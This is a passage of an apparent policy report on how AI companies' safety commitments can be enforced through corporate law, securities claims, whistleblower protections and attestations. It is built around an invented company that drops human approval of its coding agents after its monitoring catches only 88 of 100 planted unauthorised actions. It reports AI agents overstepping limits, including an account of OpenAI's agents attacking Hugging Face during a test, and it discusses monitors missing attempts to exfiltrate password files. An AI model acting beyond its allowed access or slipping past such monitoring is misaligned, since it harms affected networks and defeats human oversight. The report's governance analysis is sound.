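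In January 2023, a judge extended the duty to officers in a suit by McDonald's shareholders, who accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. He held that officers have to watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upwards. About five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings with new training and policies. If the invented company's head of engineering knew about the 88 and kept that from the board, that officer could be liable even if the directors were not.

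### A broken policy and a broken law

Shareholders do not necessarily have an oversight claim against directors when a company breaks its own policy. In 2020, Russian hackers attacked SolarWinds, a software company, and through it reached thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the directors had neglected cybersecurity. The judge accepted that this was a central risk for such a business, but he dismissed the case in 2022. The shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law, and a weak reporting system did not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

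Shareholders of the drug company Clovis Oncology did better in 2019. Clovis had committed to a trial protocol for its lung cancer drug that counted a tumour's response only after a second scan confirmed it. According to the complaint, managers also counted unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective, and the directors ignored signs of this. The protocol resembles the invented commitment, since the company had agreed to a test in advance and then reported a more convenient result. The claim was strong because drug regulations backed the protocol.

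SB 53 could do the same for the promise about 95 planted actions. If the company has put the promise in its statutory framework, lifting the rule at 88 breaks the law. Directors may take large business risks, but they may not knowingly let a company break the law because it is profitable. The framework must also describe the internal governance for carrying it out, so a board that received no reports about the framework would find it hard to argue that it had made an effort.

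The shareholder would still need evidence that the directors knew, or had chosen not to find out. The damages might also be small, because a derivative lawsuit recovers only what the company has lost. Until an agent causes harm, that may be only its legal costs and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The directors of an AI company could hardly deny that autonomous agents are a central risk. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so a shareholder would struggle to argue that the board had no system at all for overseeing that risk. The shareholder would have to show that the committee had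 received a warning and deliberately ignored it.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit, as stated on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

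Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The directors must weigh the interests of a hospital whose network an AI agent enters, but the hospital has no claim against them if they weigh those interests badly.

Section 365 also makes the balancing duty easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless their decision was so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the report, discussed the 88 and concluded that tired human reviewers were no safer would almost certainly meet that test. Directors who never heard about the 88 cannot have made an informed decision to accept it, though they could reply that they had made no decision at all.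 Even if the shareholder wins, section 365 generally rules out treating a failure to balance as bad faith when the directors had no conflict, so the realistic remedy is a court order rather than damages.

Section 367 limits who can ask for that order. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's sale of shares makes an enormous difference here. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which a 2% stake would cost

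$$0.02 \times \$1.5 \text{ trillion} = \$30 \text{ billion}.$$

After a listing, about 27,000 shares would be enough at $74 a share, the middle of Anthropic's price range. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could a group of wealthy individuals who cared about AI safety, provided they bought the shares before the misconduct they wanted to challenge.

Public benefit status may help directors who want to be cautious more than shareholders who want to force them to be cautious. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes Anthropic's warning that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. An investor who sued because the company lost sales by keeping human approval would have a very weak case.

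### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the Trust holds a single special share with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold another special share through a separate company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can control it if a simple majority decides.

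The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or order him to restore a safeguard. It would have to persuade the directors it elected to act, or replace them, and the board could then give the order. This is a serious power, and the chief executive would know the Trust had it. But five part-time trustees may hesitate to remove directors over one broken promise, especially if the directors say the agents are safe.

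Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Trust has a smaller role in particular safety decisions. The company briefs it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. The Trust can request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could object to lowering a threshold from 95 to 85 but could not veto it. Staff reports of possible breaches go to the board in quarterly updates, and the company has not promised to send them to the Trust. The trustees may therefore have to ask the right question to notice a breach like the invented one.

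GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, and thought this would be little burden. The requirement would also help shareholders in court, because the directors could not claim that managers had decided without them, and the minutes would record what the directors knew.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the October filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then be considerably stronger, but that may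 be many years away.

It is also hard to make the trustees act. Anthropic set up the Trust as a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue for neglect. The 2023 design let the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement, although the Trust is supposed to resist financial pressure from both.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its undertakings

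OpenAI began as a charity, which gives public officials a role that they do not have at Anthropic. In October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, turned the business beneath it into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change after OpenAI gave them several undertakings:

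- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards, or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair will sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
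- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, will have no seat on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI will give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The promise to consider only the mission goes further than section 365, under which directors may trade some safety for profit. The committee also has a direct power that Anthropic's Trust lacks. A committee like this at the invented company could order managers, within days of learning about the 88, to restore the approval rule, without replacing any directors or proving anything in court.

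The committee's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the company was mostly supervised by its own directors. The committee's power to stop releases would also have helped little in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee can review safety practices during development too, but to prevent the attack it would have had to spot the weakness before the test began.

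| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The existing trustees | The Foundation's existing directors |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and removes a majority | Appoints and removes every director |
| Power over a single safety decision | Must approve a risk report only when the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Its safety committee can require safeguards or stop a release |
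| Who can overrule it | The founders and employees together, as thezvi reads the filing | The Foundation's board could change the committee's members, within the limits of the undertakings |
| Who can make it act | The company and some large shareholders, under the 2023 design | The two attorneys general |

OpenAI made its commitments to the two states, so a user or an investor has no obvious way to enforce them. The attorneys general also agreed to the structure they now oversee, which might make them reluctant to admit that it has failed. California's lawsuit in November 2026 suggests that its attorney general, at least, is willing to take OpenAI to court.

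### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI and its leaders had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that he had known about its commercial plans and was now a competitor trying to slow it down.

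Attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose. California also lets the charity's directors and officers sue, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in its assets. An ordinary donor usually cannot sue, because a donor gives up the right to control the money. Musk argued that his donations to OpenAI came with specific promises. In March 2025 the federal judge in Oakland refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but she later let a jury hear his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

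In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk was a large donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers and years of private correspondence with the founders. Someone who had only read OpenAI's mission statement would have been in a much weaker position from the start. When a charity breaks a promise, a state attorney general or a dissenting director who sues promptly is still more likely to enforce it than a donor or a member of the public.

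### What investors can sue over

Investors who bought or sold a company's shares can also sue it for misleading them. Under rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show a materially false or misleading statement, an intention to deceive or serious recklessness, reliance on the statement, and a loss that it caused. When a company's shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that investors relied on the market price, and therefore on public statements that affected it, so an investor doesn't have to prove that they read the safety policy.

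Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives more protection to people who buy shares in a public offering. If the registration statement, which a company files to sell shares, contained a material falsehood when it took effect, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Buyers must be able to trace their shares to that registration statement, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is simplest for someone who bought directly in the offering.

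General promises of good conduct rarely support either claim. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code. They argued that the company had misled them by praising the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it. The invented promise is more open to such claims because it states how the company operates a particular product, and one score is enough to show that the statement has become false.

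A warning that something could happen can be misleading if it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which described such problems as things that could happen, had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this. The invented company would have the same problem if it lifted the rule in June and wrote in August that it "may fail to meet" its safety commitments.

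### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the document described risks, including the risk that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic described its decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls, and said it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

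Anthropic also avoided promising to fulfil its mission, stating that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Public shareholders can vote, but the founders' 50.1% means that they cannot win a general vote against the founders. The Los Angeles Times columnist therefore overstates the problem in complaining that public shareholders would have no voice in how the company is run. Anthropic also warned investors that shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, 2026).

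Anthropic told investors that it might give up profitable opportunities for its mission. But thezvi read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development alone, though it would let outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the board can change it as long as Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. An investor who bought after reading these passages would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had promised never to relax its safeguards or never to delay a model. That would matter to anyone who lost money because of the pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November.

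The warnings give less protection when they concern present facts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold. If it had already reached that conclusion on 2 November, "may" would have been misleading in much the way that Alphabet's wording allegedly was. Nothing public shows that it had, and Anthropic probably removed most of the risk of a claim by correcting the text before the sale. A company's opinion does not become a false statement just because an outside expert read uncertain evidence differently, so a plaintiff would need more than METR's view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

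Federal law also gives companies a safe harbour for predictions that carry meaningful warnings. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so in an offering Anthropic would have to rely on older court decisions under which specific warnings can make an optimistic prediction immaterial. Those decisions protect only statements about the future, so they would not help a company that wrote "people approve every online action" after it had turned approval off.

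These claims give developers a reason to disclose more and promise less. A company that tells investors it may change its safety policy at any time reduces its liability for changing it. The disclosure is also useful to everyone else because it shows how little the policy binds the company.

### Who could sue over the 88, and when

Suppose the invented company is a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware. It lifts the approval rule on 1 June, and the test report leaks on 1 September. A pension fund has owned $5 million of the company's shares since January.

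The fund should begin by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, if there is a credible basis to suspect it. The leaked report would supply that basis. Boeing's shareholders obtained hundreds of thousands of pages before filing their complaint. But Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, and it now mainly covers formal records such as board minutes and materials given to directors. If managers sent the 88 to the board, the fund would probably see it there. If they kept it in an engineering folder, the fund might find only that the board minutes contain no mention of monitoring. That omission would support a claim like the one in *Marchand*, though the fund could not point to any deaths or large loss.

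| Claim | Who could bring it | Key documents | Likely result | Time after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of records | The pension fund | The promise and the leaked report | Board minutes and papers | Months |
| Failure of oversight | The fund, on the company's behalf | Minutes showing that the board ignored the risk or the 88; the SB 53 framework, if the promise is in it | Damages paid to the company, or a settlement with new safety procedures | Two to four years |
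| Failure to balance | The fund, since it owns more than $2 million of shares | Evidence that the directors decided without the test result, or had a conflict | An order to make a proper decision, and perhaps to restore approval in the meantime | Months for an urgent order, if the judge grants one |
| Misleading investors | Someone who bought between 1 June and 1 September and lost money when the truth came out | The promise, investor filings and proof that the price fell because of the news | Money for the investor | Several years |

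The times are rough guesses based on earlier cases. Only the balancing claim has much chance of changing what the agents do during the breach, but the law also defers to directors most on that claim. A judge might order the board to read the report and decide again, and the board could then hold a careful meeting, accept the 88 and leave the rule off. If the promise were in an SB 53 framework, the fund could ask for more, because the directors could not lawfully choose to keep breaking it. But they could amend the framework immediately and publish their reasons within 30 days.

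The securities claim would be even less effective at enforcing the approval rule. If the share price fell by $2 on the news, an investor with 1,000 shares might recover up to $2,000, and the company could pay without changing any settings. The threat of many such claims might still make executives more careful about leaving an outdated promise online.

The directors need none of these procedures. A single director who learned about the 88 in June could demand a board meeting, and a majority could restore human approval the same day. The pension fund could not even have asked for the minutes then, because before the leak it had no credible basis to suspect anything was wrong.

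## What can whistleblowers do about a breach that only insiders see?

In the invented case, only employees know that the monitoring caught 88 of 100 planted actions, and perhaps only the few who ran the test or read the result. Until one of them speaks up, neither the pension fund nor an attorney general has a reason to ask for the report.

An employee who reports the breach doesn't gain a right to enforce the promise. Whistleblower law protects her from punishment for passing on information, but someone else decides what to do with it. If the company fires her, she can sue over the firing and win while its AI agents continue to act without human approval.

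### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That probably includes an engineer who runs the test with planted actions, but probably not a contractor, or a salesperson who finds the score in a shared folder.

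The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's other rules, including the duty to follow its published framework.

A covered employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, advocacy groups, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office has to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who told only that office would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older and more general whistleblower law, which covers reports of an employer's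 lawbreaking to any government agency.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If the engineer files a report on 2 June, the day after the company lifts the approval rule, the directors might not see it until the end of August. Sharing it would still create a record that the directors had received a warning, which a shareholder would need for an oversight claim.

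SB 53 gives employees strong remedies for retaliation. The engineer has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to fire her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order during the case, and must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

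The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her colleagues may not be able to either.

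Critics of SB 53 have focused on who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong when a developer violates its own framework, because SB 53 preserves every other employee's right to report the violation under section 1102.5. The word is fairer for warnings about dangers that break no law, since section 1102.5 does not cover them and SB 53 protects only the covered employees who give them.

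### A rule that exists only inside the company

Suppose the promise about 95 planted actions appears only in an engineering manual, and the engineer tells the attorney general that only 88 were caught. Lifting the rule breaks no law by itself, so SB 53's second ground doesn't apply. The first ground requires a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 defines that so narrowly that missing 12 planted attempts to do things like send out a password file would not show one. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her either, because a company manual is not a law or a regulation. The company could probably fire her for the report.

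She is better protected if she can connect the breach to a public statement by the company. If the company still says on its website that "a person stays in control of everything our agents do online", she has good reason to think it is deceiving customers, which is illegal. The law protects her if that belief is reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. So a report that quotes both the score and the web page is much safer for her than one with only the score. SB 53 would also protect her if the company's framework committed it to following the manual.

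An engineer in New York could also argue that the state's general whistleblower law protects her. It covers employees, former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't require a potential disaster with 50 victims, but she would still have to explain how unapproved actions online might hurt somebody.

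### The federal bill

Congress has considered a whistleblower law written for AI employees but has not passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 he tried to speed it through by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The retaliation rules could also pass as part of a larger bill, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a section on them.

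The bill is broader than SB 53 in several ways. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a supervisor, a regulator or any member of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back, with double back pay. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report, or an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court.

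Gitau and colleagues support the bill but found gaps that would affect the invented case. The bill protects reports about violations of federal law, so a report that the company had broken its SB 53 framework would not qualify on that ground. The engineer would have a better chance of protection if she reported the outdated web page as consumer deception, which federal law prohibits. The bill also covers substantial dangers, but only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond". The company could say that it did respond, by testing its monitoring, discussing the 88 and deciding that this was good enough. To qualify for protection, the engineer would then have to prove that this judgement was wrong.

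The bill does not cover outside evaluators whom the developer neither employs nor contracts with individually. These evaluators may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its best test results. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who gets access to a private AI system under a written agreement. They cite what happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. Two senators who wrote that protection complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

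The table applies the US rules to an engineer who reports the 88 to the attorney general or a federal agency.

| Law | Promise in the SB 53 framework | Promise only on the website | Promise only in an internal manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected, if she is a covered employee | Protected, if she reasonably believes the page misleads people about catastrophic risk | Not protected without signs of catastrophic danger |
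| Section 1102.5 | Protected | Protected, if she reasonably believes the page is illegal deception | Not protected |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Protected only if she also reports a federal violation or a danger | Protected, if she reasonably believes the page breaks federal law | Protected only if there is a substantial danger and the company's response is inadequate |

### Europe and the securities laws

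The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, so an evaluator's staff would have a much better claim than under the American bill. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. She can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

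Neither the directive nor the AI Act turns a company's promise into law. To be protected, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to think that lifting the rule had left a serious risk badly managed, in breach of the Act. The directive helps somewhat by also covering conduct that defeats the purpose of a legal rule. But it works through each member state's employment law, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it, while one in San Francisco may have no job protection even if the EU's AI Office welcomes her report.

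Securities law gives insiders a financial reason to come forward. If a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements or other means to obstruct people who want to contact it. The engineer would have to show that the company had misled investors, for example by telling them that people approved every online action. A private company could be liable too, since fraud rules cover private share sales. If the SEC acted on the tip, it would be enforcing honesty towards investors rather than the autonomy commitment itself, so a corrected filing might satisfy it.

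### Channels inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers' own procedures cover breaches of voluntary safety policies, which most of these laws omit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned that officer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation under its Raising Concerns Policy, and the company says it will investigate reports and correct any breaches it confirms.

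At the invented company, a channel like this would be the quickest way to fix the problem if managers had made an honest mistake. It would be much less useful if the executives who received the report had decided to lift the rule themselves. A promise not to retaliate is also a company promise, but employees have a better chance of enforcing it than the public because American courts sometimes treat a definite assurance in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract.

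OpenAI's exit agreements show why employees might distrust internal channels. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

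That dispute influenced later proposals. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the federal bill. SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. But a California developer can still use a contract to stop those employees from giving the same facts to a journalist.

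Public cases from 2025 or 2026 in which an employee's report led a government to act on a broken autonomy commitment are hard to find. Unpublicized cases may exist, since such reports are usually confidential. The closest example concerns a different kind of AI rule. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. Whoever supplied the document, it prompted these responses through the press, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

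In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, an insider could help most by showing what the company's staff foresaw. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards, and the Los Angeles Times reports that his office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". An outside expert can say what OpenAI should have foreseen, but the state needs messages or testimony from staff to show what they did foresee.

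### Suing on the government's behalf

The federal False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. It lets a private person with inside knowledge sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit. She files in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If it does, she usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she can continue alone for 25% to 30%.

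A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, does not need an injury of her own. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the government has in effect assigned her part of its claim, so the government's injury gives her standing. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because they let private people exercise government power. Other courts have rejected that argument, but the ruling makes the qui tam model less secure than its long history suggests.

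Employees have already used the Act over broken security promises. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with the security rules in its federal contracts. In 2022, Aerojet agreed to pay $9 million, and Markus received $2.61 million.

For the Act to reach the invented promise, the company would first have to sell its agents to the government. The contract would also need several terms:

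- **The promise itself.** The company must keep human approval until a named evaluator confirms the score of 95. A term requiring it only to "follow its safety policy" would let it amend the policy the day before sending an invoice.
- **A signed certification with each invoice.** The company states that the approval rule was in force throughout the billing period, or that the evaluator had confirmed the score.
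- **A reason the promise matters to payment.** The agency states that it would not buy unsupervised agents at that price.
- **A duty to report every test result.** The company then cannot say that nobody asked about the 88.

Regular certification of this kind may become more common. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would require Defense Department suppliers with at least $100 million in AI contracts to report their security measures and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The bill concerns theft, sabotage and insider threats, but an agency could use the same schedule for an approval rule.

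The third term deals with materiality, a demanding legal test. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a clinic that billed a public health programme for treatment by unlicensed and poorly supervised staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because it hides the breach of a requirement, but only if the requirement was material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency learns about the 88 and keeps paying, the company can argue that 95 was never material to the agency's decision.

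Suppose the company charges the agency $2 million a month, lifts the rule on 1 June and sends three false certifications before the engineer sues. The Act triples the government's loss. If a court treated the whole price as lost, the damages would be

$$3 \times 3 \times \$2 \text{ million} = \$18 \text{ million},$$

and the engineer would receive $2.7 million to $4.5 million if the Justice Department took over. The company would reply that the agents had done useful work, which could reduce the loss considerably. The case might also stay secret for years while the government investigated, and the usual remedy is money. The agency could restore human approval much faster by threatening to cancel the contract.

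California could extend the model beyond procurement by letting employees seek SB 53's civil penalty on the state's behalf, perhaps after giving the attorney general 60 days to act.

### Secrets, mistakes and who receives the report

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A report on the 12 planted actions that the monitoring missed, for example, would help an attacker. That is a reason to use controlled channels, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who copied the test report to expose conduct that broke the manual but no law might not be protected.

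Employees can also be wrong. The engineer may have seen the result from an old version of the monitoring, while a newer one scored 96 and the evaluator confirmed it. The attorney general could settle that quickly by asking for the confirmation, because the promise specifies a score and who confirms it. A report that monitoring was not "sufficiently effective" could take months to investigate and might turn out to be a disagreement between colleagues. It is still sensible to protect employees who make honest mistakes, since few would report anything if they could lose their job over one error.

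Anonymity may offer little protection to someone who reports a fact that few people know. If five people received the test report, an anonymous complaint that quotes its figure of 88 leaves the company with five suspects. Legal protection then matters more than a secure web form, so any campaign for tips that relies mainly on confidentiality has a weakness.

What a report achieves then depends largely on who receives it. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws she could use, including the state's data-security law, federal anti-hacking law and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. A tip about the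 88 would be more useful to her than to an agency that collects incident reports but cannot sue.

Congress may also become more interested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could subpoena the test report and question the chief executive about it in public, but it could not order the company to restore human approval.

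## Do public attestations and outside audits make a commitment enforceable?

Nobody outside the invented company will learn about the 88 unless someone leaks the test report. A public attestation is a signed, dated statement of whether the company kept a named commitment over a stated period. It would make staying quiet harder, because the company would have to disclose the breach, lie about it or visibly fail to publish the statement. An outside audit can then check whether the statement is true.

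### Turning a promise into a statement of fact

A company can sign a dated statement about its past conduct, such as "Between 1 April and 30 June, a person approved every action our agents took online." The company's logs can show that this statement was false, whereas a promise about the future does not become a lie just because the company later breaks it. If the statement is false, an attorney general can use the laws against deceiving consumers, and perhaps SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the statement is signed and dated, the company also can't explain it away as an old web page that nobody remembered to update.

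An attestation gives nobody a new right to sue and doesn't oblige the company to restore human approval. A company can truthfully report that it broke its promise in June and still let its agents act without that approval.

Congress used signed statements in a similar way in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. For each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a report they know to be false can go to prison for up to 20 years.

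The evidence on executive certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is mixed. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A signature proves little if the signatory can plausibly say that others hid the facts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed business decisions, such as discretionary spending, to reach profit targets. An AI developer could similarly report its score honestly but make the test easier.

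Outside checks seem to help. The Act also requires auditors to examine the internal controls of larger public companies, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts at a higher rate. But exempt companies are smaller, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

### An attestation for the invented commitment

Suppose the company lifts the approval rule on 1 June. An honest attestation for that quarter could read:

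> 1. We promised that our coding agents would not act on the open internet without human approval of each action until an outside evaluator confirmed that our monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted unauthorised actions.
> 2. This statement covers 1 April to 30 June. We did not keep the promise for the whole period. On 1 June we stopped requiring approval, for all customers.
> 3. We tested the monitoring once, on 28 May. We used 72 planted actions that were easy to recognise and 28 that we disguised as routine work. We started no other test in this period, including any that we abandoned.
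> 4. The monitoring caught 88 of the 100. No outside evaluator has confirmed this result.
> 5. We know of one other exception. On 14 April a software fault let agents act without approval for 40 minutes.
> 6. I have read the test report and the record of changes to the approval setting. I have asked the heads of engineering and security whether they know of anything that contradicts this statement.
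> 7. If we learn that any of this is wrong, or change the approval rule again, we will publish a correction within two working days.
>
> Signed by the chief executive, 10 July

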